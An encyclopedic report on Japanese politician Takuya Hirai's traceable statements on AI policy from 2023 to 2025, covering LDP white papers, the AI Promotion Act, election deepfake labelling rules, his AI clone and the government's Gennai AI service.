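# Takuya Hirai's interviews and speeches on AI policy, 2023–2025

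## Hirai's positions and the record of his statements

Takuya Hirai (平井卓也) is a politician in Japan's main governing party, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and was the country's first Minister for Digital Transformation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he led the party body behind the LDP's proposals on generative AI. He also ran the party's public relations. These two jobs made him an obvious person to ask about AI in government and AI-made falsehoods in election campaigns, but few of his answers from 2023 to 2025 can be traced, and it is easy to mistake the words of a colleague, Masaaki Taira, for his.

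A few terms recur in the Japanese debate of those years. Disinformation is false information spread to deceive, while misinformation is false information spread without that intent. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered sound or images that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. An AI clone imitates a particular person's way of speaking and answering, in Hirai's case with his consent. Soft law means guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty. In May 2025 parliament passed Japan's first AI-specific law, the AI Promotion Act, which promotes AI research and use and sets no direct penalties. Gennai is the Digital Agency's generative AI service for government employees, described in the agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026).

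### Career and party posts

Hirai comes from Takamatsu, in Kagawa prefecture on the island of Shikoku. He studied English at Sophia University, worked for the advertising company Dentsu and became president of Nishinippon Broadcasting, a regional broadcaster that his family owns. He entered the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, in June 2000. TEAMZ's *平井 卓也*, a speaker profile from a company that runs a technology summit, describes his subsequent specialisation in IT and digital policy. He chaired the LDP's committee on IT strategy, became minister for IT in October 2018 (with science and space policy in the same portfolio) and took charge of digital reform in 2020. He became the Digital Agency's first minister when it opened on 1 September 2021 and held the office until 4 October that year. He therefore made his 2023–2025 statements on generative AI as a party official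 and member of parliament, not as a minister.

One of his party posts was head of the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, the LDP's digital policy body. The LDP named him as its head in a notice of 11 May 2023. nishio (2023) keeps a machine translation of the notice in *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*. Hirai was also head of the body on 13 October 2026, when it first met under its new name, the AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, to hear a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic on cyberattacks. Akinai (2026) reported the meeting for a small news site in *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取*.

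Hirai's other post was head of the party's public relations headquarters. The earliest firm date for it is 29 October 2024, when the Tokyo AI company alt Inc. listed both posts among his titles in a press release, *alt.ai creates personal AI/digital clone of former House of Representatives member* (2024). TEAMZ gives both posts as current in an undated profile, which credits him with nine election victories where alt Inc. counted eight. Japan held eight general elections from 2000 to 2021, a ninth on 27 October 2024 and the next in February 2026. TEAMZ therefore wrote the profile after October 2024 and, unless the count was out of date, before February 2026. None of these sources gives the day on which Hirai took up or left either post. He likely held his post at the digital headquarters without a break from 2023 to 2026, but the sources do not prove it.

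alt Inc.'s title describes Hirai as a "former member" of the lower house, where he has held a seat since 2000. The description was accurate from 9 October 2024, when the prime minister dissolved the house and ended every member's term, until the election on 27 October. It was out of date when alt Inc. published the text two days after the election, but the text's count of eight victories and its link to a page on Hirai's site labelled "202410" suggest that alt Inc. wrote it during the campaign.

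The alt Inc. release also gives Hirai's constituency as Kagawa 1st district, but he has represented the Shikoku proportional bloc since 2021. The discrepancy arises because Japanese candidates can run in a district and on their party's regional list in the same election, and those who lose the district can still enter parliament from the list, as Hirai did in 2021.

### How a party paper reaches the government

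A headquarters in the LDP is a group of members of parliament who work on one field of policy. The digital headquarters sits under the Political Research Council, which approves policy for the whole party. For a narrower question, the headquarters sets up a project team, which hears experts and drafts a paper. If the council approves the paper, it becomes party policy, and the party presents it to the prime minister or the responsible minister. An AI white paper has no legal force, so its proposals take effect only if the cabinet takes them up, a ministry writes them into its guidelines or parliament passes a law.

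The first AI white paper took about three months to prepare and deliver. The AI project team started on 3 February 2023 with Taira in the chair, according to a timeline in *生成AIの産業における可能性* ("The potential of generative AI in industry") that Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of AI at the University of Tokyo, drew up for a government meeting in 2024. By 30 March the team had a draft, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), marked strictly confidential. It finished the summary, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), on 13 April. Taira then announced that the Political Research Council had approved the paper, along with a companion paper on web3 (internet services built on blockchains). On 9 May the two teams, both chaired by Taira, handed their papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his office.

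That handover took place on 9 May 2023. Official pages confirm the year, which needed checking because the party also produced an AI white paper in the spring of 2024 and the LDP's notice was available only in nishio's copy. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) ("New strategy in Stage II"), dated 11 April 2024 and posted on the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' site, dates the project team's first paper to April 2023. The paper that Kishida received had the subtitle "Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI", which belongs to the 2023 document.

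Two days later, on 11 May 2023, the government's AI Strategy Council held its first discussion, with Matsuo in the chair. The handover of the white paper came too late to have led to the council, which the government must have been preparing before the ceremony. The paper's ideas could have reached the government through Matsuo, who advised the party that spring and whose assessments the project team quoted in the paper. In Japan, a formal handover often comes near the end of such contacts, so its date is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

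The LDP project team rated its own influence highly. In its 2024 paper, it called its first paper the Big Bang of Japanese AI. In the slide version, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), it stated that the government had carried out or was carrying out most of the 2023 proposals.

The digital headquarters also issues a broader yearly paper in its own name, *Digital Nippon*. The LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), published on 16 May 2023, dealt with government reform, and the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024, dealt with data strategy. The digital minister received the next edition on 20 May 2025, according to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025* (2025). The next minister received the 2026 edition on 21 May 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026). These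 papers reach the government every May, in time for the strategies and budget requests that ministries prepare over the summer. They include about a chapter on AI, while the AI white papers cover only AI. The AI papers had a new author by 2026, when an AI and web3 subcommittee of the headquarters wrote the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), dated 19 May.

### Hirai's words, reports about him and party papers

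There are three kinds of evidence about Hirai's views, and they differ considerably in strength. The first is his own words, in a recording, transcript or direct quotation. The second is reports and press releases about him, whose reliability depends on who wrote them and why; alt Inc., for instance, was advertising a product. The third is party documents, which the LDP issued while Hirai led the body responsible for them. They are good evidence of the party's aims but poor evidence of his own views.

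The title page of the first AI white paper names the digital headquarters, which Hirai led, and beneath it the AI project team, which Taira led. The paper's proposals can be attributed to a team within Hirai's headquarters, but it would be unfair to say that Hirai argued for them. In its notice of the handover, the LDP mentions Hirai only once, in brackets, as head of the headquarters. It does not quote him or place him in the prime minister's office on 9 May. The *Digital Nippon* papers are somewhat closer to him because the headquarters itself wrote them, but they are still a committee's work and not a record of his own statements.

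If alt Inc.'s clone of Hirai answers a question in his manner, the answer is a program's output, and only Hirai's own side of the conversation counts as his words.

The most likely mistake is to confuse Hirai with Masaaki Taira. Hirai's surname is 平井 and Taira's is 平, so a search for 平 finds both men. Both have been digital minister, and both worked on AI in the same party headquarters. Their given names, 卓也 (Takuya) and 将明 (Masaaki), tell them apart, and so do the dates. Taira was digital minister from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025, so "the digital minister" in a news item from most of 2025 is Taira, while "the first digital minister" is Hirai. The OECD's *AI-Driven Foreign Election Interference Prompts Japanese Government Response* (2025), an AI-written entry in a register of AI incidents, could cause this confusion because it summarises Taira's remarks on foreign interference in the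 July 2025 election, a subject on which a reader might expect to find Hirai.

The division of labour between Hirai and Taira changed over time. In 2023 Taira chaired the team that wrote on AI, and Hirai headed the organisation above it. In May 2025 Taira, by then a minister, received *Digital Nippon 2025* from his former colleagues. By November 2026, when Kuramae and Ito interviewed him for *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）】何かあれば､政府は米フロンティアAI企業と緊密連携できるようになっている* (2026), Taira headed the party's cyber headquarters and Hirai led the one for AI and digital society. Both men now have the title 本部長 (head of headquarters) and deal with AI-driven cyberattacks, so they are easier to confuse than they were in the period under study.

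### What survives from 2023 to 2025

The table lists the traceable occasions when Hirai spoke about AI, or when a body he led dealt with AI and he might have spoken. Only the interview with his clone is a dated public appearance of his own.

| Date | Occasion and venue | Language | Subject | What survives of Hirai's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2023 | Project teams hand their papers to Kishida at the Prime Minister's Office | Japanese | AI and web3 white papers | None. The LDP's notice, in nishio's translation, names him only as head of the headquarters |
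| By 29 October 2024 | Interview with his AI clone, on his own YouTube channel | Presumably Japanese | The clone | A video, to which alt Inc. links; the release has no transcript and no quotation |
| 20 May 2025 | Digital headquarters presents *Digital Nippon 2025* to Taira | Japanese | Digital policy, including AI | None. The Digital Agency names only Taira |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses a meeting of the digital headquarters | Not stated | Not stated | None. Akinai mentions the talk and no reply from Hirai |
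| Undated, probably between late 2024 and early 2026 | TEAMZ summit | Not stated | Not stated | None. TEAMZ gives a biography without a session or a date |

The TEAMZ entry is the weakest of the five. Organisers publish speaker lists in advance and speakers sometimes withdraw, so the listing does not prove that Hirai spoke, and the biography does not include what he said on stage. The entry is useful only for dating the posts he held in his party.

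The evidence for 2023 consists of party papers and a notice, with no direct statement by Hirai. For 2024 there is one video on a narrow subject. For 2025 there are meetings of his headquarters, but none of his remarks. There is no dated interview on election disinformation, the choice between soft law and legislation, or Japan's competitiveness, although his posts covered all three. The earliest direct quotation in the evidence comes from the October 2026 hearing, after the period covered here.

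The way the LDP runs its policy meetings partly explains why even a chairman who speaks at them regularly can leave almost no public record. In an undated LDP paper, *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言* ("Proposals on the organisation and running of the digital headquarters"), the party's "reverse mentors", who advise their seniors, noted that these meetings keep both speakers and remarks confidential to encourage open debate. They complained that the party publishes hardly any of the materials and that good discussion stays inside the governing parties.

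That practice explains the missing party briefings better than the missing interviews, which probably exist. Hirai has his own website and video channel, the Diet (Japan's parliament) publishes verbatim records of its debates, and a former digital minister seldom goes three years without talking to the Japanese press. A quotation from any of those sources, with a date and his full name in Japanese characters, would be better evidence than any of the party papers listed above.

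## AI risks, election disinformation and legal rules

Cyberattacks are the only AI danger that Hirai is known to have named in his own words, and he did so in October 2026. From 2023 to 2025, Japanese politicians argued more about false or harmful output from AI systems and deliberate disinformation in elections. No dated statement by Hirai on either issue has been found, so it is unknown whether he wanted legislation, soft law, technical safeguards or public education. There is also no record of his views on loss of control, the fear that people could become unable to direct or stop an advanced AI system.

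These dangers call for different remedies. An AI system can produce a false or harmful answer without anyone intending it, so the developer and the user who relies on the answer are the obvious people to act. Election disinformation starts with someone who wants to deceive voters, and a law can target that person, the platform that spreads the message or the company whose tool made it. A cyberattack is already a crime, and the main policy question is how to defend against it.

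### From binding rules to the AI Promotion Act

In its 2023 white paper, the AI project team in Hirai's headquarters asked the government to consider laws for areas of grave risk, such as serious human rights violations, national security and improper interference in democratic processes. The party had thus identified election interference as a risk well before the campaigns of 2024 made it a national issue.

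Early in 2024, some members of the team submitted a private draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI", which the law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2024) described in a newsletter that February. The draft would have regulated developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products build) of a certain scale and purpose. Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* relayed a newspaper report that the team would draft rules with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. The team wanted the rules to address disinformation and the infringement of rights.

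The LDP called for regulation in February, according to Japan Up Close (2024), and in April it moved to include AI models that pose extreme risks. The second white paper, which has a chapter on safety, also came out in April. By then the party was considering duties for a handful of powerful developers, a more specific plan than the 2023 list of grave risks. Hirai neither supports nor opposes that plan in his known statements.

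The plan was in line with international expectations. In early 2024, new regulatory frameworks seemed imminent in the major developed economies, including Japan, according to *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The government set up a study group on AI rules in August 2024. The group compiled an interim report in February 2025, and parliament based the AI Promotion Act on it, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*. The government introduced the bill without penalties while Taira, whose team had worked on penalties a year earlier, was digital minister.

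The upper house passed the bill on 28 May 2025 with the votes of the LDP, its partner Komeito and three opposition parties, as reported in Asia News Network's *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). Most of the Act concerns the government. It creates a strategic headquarters of the entire cabinet, led by the prime minister, which must draw up a basic plan for AI research and use. Businesses must "cooperate" with government initiatives, but the Act gives them no specific obligations, according to The Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide for lawyers.

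The government can investigate and give guidance if AI harms people's rights or interests, according to the Miami Herald. The law firm Clifford Chance pointed out in *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025) that the bill also let the government take "necessary measures", a phrase broad enough to cover many actions. Japanese newspapers took it to include publishing the names of developers and users who had seriously infringed citizens' rights. That could hurt a company that depends on its reputation, but it would do little to deter an anonymous account that spreads a fake video.

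The Act omits the duties for powerful developers that LDP members drafted in 2024. It also sets no penalties for companies that release harmful systems, and it gives people harmed by AI output no new claim for compensation. Victims have to rely on older law, such as the rules on defamation or copyright.

The LDP argues for limited regulation on the grounds that Japan has to both promote innovation and manage risk. If an older law already forbids a harm, a special AI law may add cost for developers without adding much protection. Ministries can also revise guidelines faster than parliament can amend a statute, which helps when the technology changes every few months. The party has looked to technical evaluation to achieve some of what legal duties would. In an urgent proposal of 19 December 2025, the LDP's digital headquarters and its AI and web3 subcommittee asked the government to strengthen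 the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the public body that develops ways to assess AI systems. They wanted developers worldwide to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. Commissioning a test would be voluntary, however, so the proposal would give the institute influence only over companies willing to work with it.

In October 2025, The Yomiuri Shimbun put the opposing case in an editorial, *Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?* It pointed to a growing number of cases in which people used generative AI to spread disinformation or commit crimes, and called for discussion of firm legal regulation. It also said the government would not win public understanding for AI if it downplayed the risks. This objection is strongest where existing law offers a remedy that victims can hardly use. For example, someone defamed by a fake video can sue, but must first find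 out who made it, and the tool's developer may be abroad and have no duty to help.

The LDP has since moved partly towards its critics' position. In a later proposal on the Act, it asked the government to study penalties for businesses that ignore official requests for information, the Miami Herald reported. The party also wanted a more active approach to services that repeatedly generate material infringing copyright. In the table of contents of its May 2026 white paper, the LDP called for a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". As of August 2026, Japan still had no comprehensive law regulating the development and use of AI, according to Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1]* (2026).

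### Hirai's publicity post and the elections of 2024 and 2025

The LDP was more willing to impose duties on social media platforms than on AI developers. This willingness to regulate platforms began with the election for governor of Hyogo, a prefecture in western Japan, on 17 November 2024. Masaaki Ito, a sociologist at Seikei University, said that disinformation and slander on social media had influenced that race. He was commenting on a newspaper survey, reported in Asia News Network's *In Japan, social media facilitates spread of radical, dubious claims*, in which 84% of respondents were concerned about the impact of such disinformation.

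On 6 December, The Japan Times (2024) reported that the LDP would hold a meeting on social media in election campaigns on 20 December, and that Hirai would attend as the party's public relations chief. The party had invited experts and the heads of companies that run election websites to lecture on the Hyogo race, the October general election and that summer's election for governor of Tokyo. The article does not quote Hirai, and because it was published two weeks before the meeting, it does not confirm that he attended.

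The party wanted the meeting to help it win new supporters online and counter disinformation, and as publicity chief, Hirai had a professional interest in both. The LDP was behind some of its rivals on social media, which had helped several smaller parties gain seats in October 2024, as The Japan News' *Political parties scrambling to see social media effectively after elections across Japan* (2025) describes. Stricter rules for platforms could therefore have protected voters and also weakened the LDP's competitors. However, the LDP was trying to catch up online, and rules that made campaign videos harder to publish would have hurt its own plans. Hirai's role gave him a stake in the outcome, but it does not show which rules he preferred.

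The governing and opposition parties began talks on false information in January 2025. The next month the LDP proposed discussing the responsibilities of platforms and commercial activity disguised as campaigning. The Japan News reported that after six meetings the parties had agreed on little more than dignified election posters and better pay for campaign workers. The parties gave freedom of expression as the reason for their caution. In a televised debate on 3 May, politicians mentioned it more than 20 times in total and argued that regulation could lead to censorship. A government official involved in the talks gave a different reason, saying that no party wanted to lead the discussions and set off an uproar online.

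Harumichi Yuasa, a professor of information law at Meiji University, doubted the argument from free expression. Japan's election law already sets the number and size of leaflets candidates may hand out, and it forbids media outlets to undermine a fair election with false or distorted reports. Yuasa thought it unfair that social media companies faced no comparable rules. His comparison is a good answer to anyone who objects to all campaign regulation, but it does not settle how far the rules should go. An official can count leaflets without judging what they say, but deciding whether a post about a candidate is false requires someone to judge political speech in the middle of a campaign, when a wrong decision can also influence the vote.

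The parties therefore went into the upper house election of 20 July 2025 without new rules. The Nation's *2025 POLLS* (2025), a report from the Jiji news agency, describes two cases from the campaign. One was a video that falsely accused Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of threatening a newscaster; a fact-checking organisation found that it came from edited footage. In the other, an opposition candidate complained that a YouTube video used an AI-generated voice like the candidate's to say things the candidate had never said. Publishing falsehoods to keep a candidate from winning was already an offence, but the internal affairs minister could only ask platforms to act. An anonymous LDP official told Jiji that monitoring every platform was "an overwhelming task", though nothing connects the remark with Hirai.

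After the vote, attention turned to foreign interference. Private data analysts had told the government about suspicious posts, and officials believed that automated accounts had spread criticism of the government. On 29 July the LDP and Komeito agreed to consider stronger regulation, including legal changes. The Japan News' *Japan's ruling coalition eyes steps against election interference* (2025) quotes the digital minister, Taira, as saying that the government had no department specifically for the problem and needed a stronger system.

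The digital headquarters then sent the government its own urgent proposal, warning that foreign interference could pose "a serious and immediate threat to the foundations of democracy". It asked the government to improve the collection and analysis of disinformation and misinformation, share information with allies, and ensure that platforms removed illegal and harmful content. The Japan Times report on the proposal does not name Hirai, but the organisation he headed was clearly willing to go beyond voluntary measures with platforms.

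### The AI labelling rule and Hirai's clone

Parliament passed the new rules in 2026 as an amendment that six governing and opposition parties, including the LDP, had submitted jointly, according to the August 2026 magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会 (2026), an association that encourages voting and clean elections. The amendment takes effect on 1 March 2027 and covers elections officially announced on or after that day.

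Anyone who distributes campaign material online will have to label images or video that AI has made or altered, and the label must appear correctly on the viewer's screen. According to the official outline of the amendment, the duty also covers material meant to stop a candidate from winning if it is distributed between the official announcement of the election and polling day. Alterations that most people would consider minor are exempt, as are images that nobody is likely to mistake for real footage. The government's one-page summary gives illustrations and animation as examples of such images. The outline lists no penalty for a missing label.

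The AI clone of Hirai is a useful test of the rule. alt Inc. intended it to draw on his experience in conversation and called it a clone in the announcement. Hirai took part willingly, and viewers of his 2024 video interview with the clone knew what they were watching. Viewers of a deepfake don't know that it is fake, and the person it depicts usually hasn't agreed to it.

Hirai's consent to the clone protects him, since the company imitated his voice and manner. Voters who might mistake the clone for him need disclosure, because a politician could mislead them with a clone he had fully approved. The labelling rule requires disclosure, so Hirai's consent would not exempt him from it.

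Suppose Hirai stands in an election after March 2027 and his office posts a clip in which a lifelike video version of the clone explains his policies. The clip would need a label because it is campaign material with AI-generated images that a viewer could mistake for real footage. If the clone appeared as a cartoon, the exemption for animation would apply. If it answered only in text or by voice, it would probably not need a label, because the outline mentions images and video but not sound. alt Inc.'s description of the 2024 clone is not enough to determine how the rule would apply to it, because the company described the clone's speech and personality but did not say whether it had a realistic face.

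A title such as "Hirai interviews his AI clone" might meet the labelling requirement for the full video, though the outline does not specify the form of the label. If a supporter reposted only one lifelike answer as campaign material, without the title, viewers would no longer see the disclosure and the supporter would have to add a label. An opponent who posted the same answer to turn voters against Hirai would have to label it during the official campaign but not a month earlier. The original video is exempt regardless because it dates from 2024.

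The rule would have done little about the two cases from July 2025. The fact-checkers traced the Ishiba video to edited footage, and Jiji's report does not mention AI in connection with it. The opposition candidate's complaint was about a voice, so the video would have needed a label only if AI had also made or altered the pictures. The amendment has two broader provisions for such cases. People who use the internet in connection with an election must not harm its fairness by publishing false or distorted claims about candidates. Large platforms must take steps to reduce the effects of information that could harm a fair election, and report on these steps every year.

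Those broader provisions carry the greater risk to free expression. A label leaves the video online and lets voters judge it, but a platform that has to reduce the effects of harmful information may remove or hide lawful posts to be safe. The internal affairs minister, a member of the sitting government, will write the guidelines for platforms. The risk depends largely on whether those guidelines protect criticism of the governing parties as firmly as they deal with fabricated footage.

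### The October 2026 hearing on cyberattacks

Anthropic's Jack Clark was the guest speaker at the hearing on 13 October 2026. Akinai, drawing on the party's notice, reports that Hirai opened the meeting by saying it was extremely likely that recent cyberattacks had involved AI. He added that people who routinely use AI and generations who do not would differ in their feel for the technology and their sense of danger.

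The notice does not explain which attacks he meant or how he knew about them. His claim was plausible, since Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had detailed information because its own product had been misused, but it also had a commercial interest in how the public understood the case.

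His remark about generations is ambiguous. He may have meant that older politicians underestimate the danger because they seldom use AI, or that younger people have become too comfortable with it. The two readings would lead to different kinds of public education, but he did not propose any in the surviving quotation, nor did he call for a law or a technical standard.

Other members of parliament at the meeting asked for closer cooperation between Anthropic, the government's National Cybersecurity Office and the AI Safety Institute, and expressed serious concern about attackers' use of the most advanced AI. Before Hirai raised the subject, his headquarters within the party had already asked in December 2025 for the institute to strengthen its ability to evaluate cybersecurity.

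## Government use of AI and Japan's competitiveness

Hirai led a party body that wanted ministries to use AI, but in his traceable statements from 2023 to 2025 he does not explain which tasks he wanted it to do or how much time he expected it to save. No dated remark of his covers confidential data, AI errors or who should be responsible for them. On industry, no traceable statement in his own words covers computing power, data, skilled workers, Japanese-built models or dependence on foreign firms. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the companies that appeared before the body he led and the papers his party issued.

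### Microsoft and alt Inc. at the digital headquarters

Microsoft representatives attended a meeting of the digital headquarters on 27 July 2023. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Writing National Assembly Response with ChatGPT"... MS to Provide AI Technology*, the Japanese press reported the next day that the government would use Microsoft's ChatGPT-based conversational AI for a year. The Digital Agency had put about 300 million yen into the contract. From that autumn, officials were to use the system to draft answers to questions in the Diet, prepare minutes and help analyse statistics. The LDP had promoted the arrangement behind the scenes and met Microsoft executives in April.

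This is fairly good evidence that the party wanted AI in ministries early and would accept a foreign supplier to get it, but poor evidence about Hirai, because the article does not quote him. Microsoft also agreed to set up dedicated facilities in Japan for confidential information. This would keep the data in Japan, but the government would still depend on a foreign company, which can raise its prices or withdraw a model wherever the servers are.

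On 18 June 2024, the Japanese supplier alt Inc. used digital clones of its chief executive and finance chief to present its plans for "personal AI" at LDP headquarters. Members of parliament then discussed the future of work, privacy and the technology's social effects with the company's staff. alt Inc. names Hirai as head of the LDP body it presented to but does not report anything he said.

Four months later, alt Inc. announced its clone of Hirai. In the Japanese version of the announcement, dated 25 October 2024, the company, not Hirai, made the sales argument that it wanted to free people from unproductive labour and help Japan cope with a shrinking workforce.

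### Building AI and using it

"Competitiveness" in this debate can mean building leading AI models, which takes chips, electricity, data, researchers and a lot of capital. It can also mean using AI well across the economy, whoever built it. A country may succeed at using AI without building any of the leading models, and policies for the two goals can conflict. For example, requiring ministries to use a Japanese model that is weaker than a foreign one would give the Japanese developer a customer but leave officials with a worse tool.

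It is unknown whether Hirai stressed government use of AI or Japan's competitiveness more. The party papers issued while he led the headquarters cover both, with a growing emphasis on use. The 2023 white paper included proposals on domestic computing power and data, and on AI in government and companies. The next year's paper had the slogan "To the most AI-friendly country in the world", as translated in its English summary, the LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024). The project team promised to strengthen competitiveness and ensure safety at the same time. It called the new period "Stage II" and argued that nobody could predict the year ahead accurately, so Japan had to respond flexibly.

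The slogan describes the conditions a country offers, not its rank among AI developers. A country can be friendly to AI by letting foreign companies build data centres, opening public data to local start-ups or getting hospitals to buy software. This breadth made the slogan easy to adopt, and alt Inc. used the phrase "AI-friendly" in its announcement of Hirai's clone that October.

*Digital Nippon 2025*, the headquarters' own paper, also leaned towards using AI. When Taira received it in May 2025, the party asked his agency to make a fresh start under the name "Digitalisation 2.0". According to the Digital Agency, the party wanted it to promote digital technology throughout society, and listed data strategy, putting AI into practice and training people with digital skills. The party also wanted the agency to return to its founding ideas. As the agency's first minister, Hirai plausibly helped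 shape that request, but nothing confirms it.

### The argument from a shrinking workforce

The government argues that Japan's shrinking working-age population will make it hard to staff public services, and that AI can help fewer staff keep them going. It also argues that companies will use AI and invest in it once officials use it safely and visibly. The Digital Agency made this case in slides from February 2026, where it called AI unavoidable if public services were to continue and treated government use as a condition for more private use.

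Japan does have a shortage of workers. The Cabinet Office reported in July 2026 that the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth, or some 15 million people, in 30 years. Fewer people are also applying to join the civil service. Between fiscal 2015 and 2024, applicants for the general-service examination for university graduates fell from 35,640 to 24,240, and those for the career-track examination from 24,297 to 18,333. The applicant figures come from the Digital Agency's *各府省庁DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2025), a set of requests to ministries about their digital work.

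Fewer applicants do not necessarily mean fewer officials, however, and demography is only one reason applications have fallen. In the same slides, the agency described working in the ministries as less and less attractive and listed remedies such as higher pay, shorter hours and more flexible work. AI might help shorten hours, but it does not address pay.

The Cabinet Office forecasts that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI together will raise labour productivity by an average of 1.3% a year. It also cites an estimate, credited to a report by the financial group Mizuho, that they could cut working time by 17.2%, equal to about 12 million workers. That conversion assumes that saved hours can be combined and reassigned to wherever workers are needed. But if a planning official saves an hour a day on summaries, a care home in Kagawa still has the same shortage of carers. The saved hour helps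 only if the official uses it for useful work that would otherwise have gone undone, or goes home earlier.

The last step, from government to companies, is the least certain, though the Digital Agency has described several ways it could work. In August 2026 it argued that officials who use AI daily should be better at guiding the industries they oversee, that safe government use should show the public what reliable AI can do, and that government demand should help Japanese developers and encourage investment. The agency had described a more concrete way in May, when it said it would release part of Gennai as open-source software, which anyone can inspect and adapt, to help local governments and companies build their own systems.

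Of these, the open-source release is the most plausible, because it gives others something they can use. A town hall has paperwork much like a ministry's, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications already publishes a guidebook for local governments on how to introduce AI, what to watch for and how others have used it. But a haulage company or a hospital has different tasks, data and legal risks, and its managers will probably want to see a competitor save money before they follow a ministry's example.

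### Gennai inside the Digital Agency

Gennai is the best practical test of the argument so far. No known source links Hirai to the service, which began long after he had left office. It is therefore evidence about a policy his party supported rather than about his own achievements.

The Digital Agency built the service in-house and opened it to all its staff in May 2025. It received the party's proposal, *Digital Nippon 2025*, that same month, too late for the proposal to have caused the launch. Alongside a general AI tool, staff received applications for particular jobs, including one that searches past Diet answers and one that helps with research into laws and regulations. When it announced the first results, the agency said it had wanted to learn how officials used the tools and what went wrong.

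Those results cover May to July 2025, when about 950 of roughly 1,200 staff, or around 80%, used Gennai. The Digital Agency reported on 29 August 2025 that they used it more than 65,000 times, an average of about 70 times each. That is roughly one use per working day.

This is a good level of adoption for a voluntary tool in its first months, and it counts against the worry that officials would ignore the service. But the agency's counts of users and uses don't show whether the answers were correct, whether checking them took longer than writing them would have, or whether anyone left the office earlier. An official who asks the same question five times because the first four answers were useless adds five uses to the total. The average may also hide a small group of frequent users and many people who tried the tool once or twice.

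The agency also surveyed its staff. A survey can show whether people find the tool helpful, but people often misjudge how much time a tool has saved them. A better test would be to give similar tasks to officials with and without Gennai and compare the time they take, including corrections, and the errors that remain.

The sample wasn't typical of the government either. The Digital Agency exists to promote digital technology, and its staff are probably more interested in AI than officials at a regional labour office. The agency was also promoting the policy it was evaluating. Its report opens with a motto that society should invest in AI now if young people are to create Japan's future.

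### The trial for 180,000 employees

Within a year, Gennai expanded from one agency to the whole government. On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 government employees be able to use it by May 2026. The Digital Agency then planned a trial for about 180,000 people in all ministries and agencies from May 2026 to March 2027, as described in its *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI" targeting 180,000 Employees*. Japan has roughly 290,000 general-service national civil servants, according to the news site Digital Today, so the trial is open to about three in five of them.

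The agency accepts that providing a tool is not enough, so it wants ministries to change their procedures, working styles and organisational culture as they introduce AI. It also wants senior officials to use AI first and a chief AI officer in each ministry to be responsible for oversight. This is sensible, but it will make AI's effect harder to measure. If a ministry simplifies a procedure and introduces Gennai in the same month, either change could explain a later fall in overtime.

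The agency plans to begin full-scale use of Gennai in fiscal 2027, based on the trial's results. It announced that plan before the trial started, so the results are more likely to affect how the government uses Gennai than whether it does.

According to the Digital Agency, officials may enter information up to "confidentiality level 2", the middle of the government's three levels, and each ministry sets its own rules within that limit. This allows a good deal of unpublished working material but excludes the most sensitive documents. Gennai runs on a closed government network, which lowers the risk of leaks but does not make its answers more accurate.

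The government relies on people to catch errors. Matsumoto, a cabinet minister, said that for one of his answers in the Diet, staff wrote a draft with Gennai and checked the facts, and he reviewed and approved the text before delivering it. The minister remains responsible, as he does when a junior official writes the draft. The staff's fact check is the weak point, because a fluent draft with one wrong figure is harder to correct than an obviously bad one, and staff who use AI because they are short of time have the least time to look for the error. Matsumoto also said that it was hard to quantify AI's share of the work, Digital Today reported. Without such a figure, or a record of hours spent before and after Gennai's introduction, the government cannot say how much time it has saved on Diet answers.

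The Diet's habits limit the gain, since an official may now draft an answer in minutes but still spend the evening on the related paperwork. In July 2026 a cross-party study group on AI and democracy complained that parliament still printed and distributed huge quantities of paper and shared information by telephone and fax. Its members argued that the Diet could hardly demand productivity from ministries and companies while exempting itself.

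Gennai also combines the two meanings of competitiveness. The Digital Agency selects Japanese-built language models for the service to preserve the country's autonomy in AI. In its 2023 contract with Microsoft, the government had put speed first. Three years later it was also using its position as a large customer to support domestic developers. For a sound comparison, officials would use Japanese and foreign models for the same work and publish how each performed. If the Japanese models do well, their developers gain a reference that private customers will take seriously. If the models do badly, the government will have to decide how much quality to give up for autonomy.

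### From an AI-friendly country to an AI-driven one

By May 2026 the party had a more ambitious slogan than its 2024 one, which had asked the country to welcome AI. *AI White Paper 2.0*, by the subcommittee within Hirai's headquarters, proposed "Structural Transformation toward an AI-Driven Nation" as the new national goal. It said that accepting AI was not enough and that Japan should redesign industry, government, daily life and national security around it.

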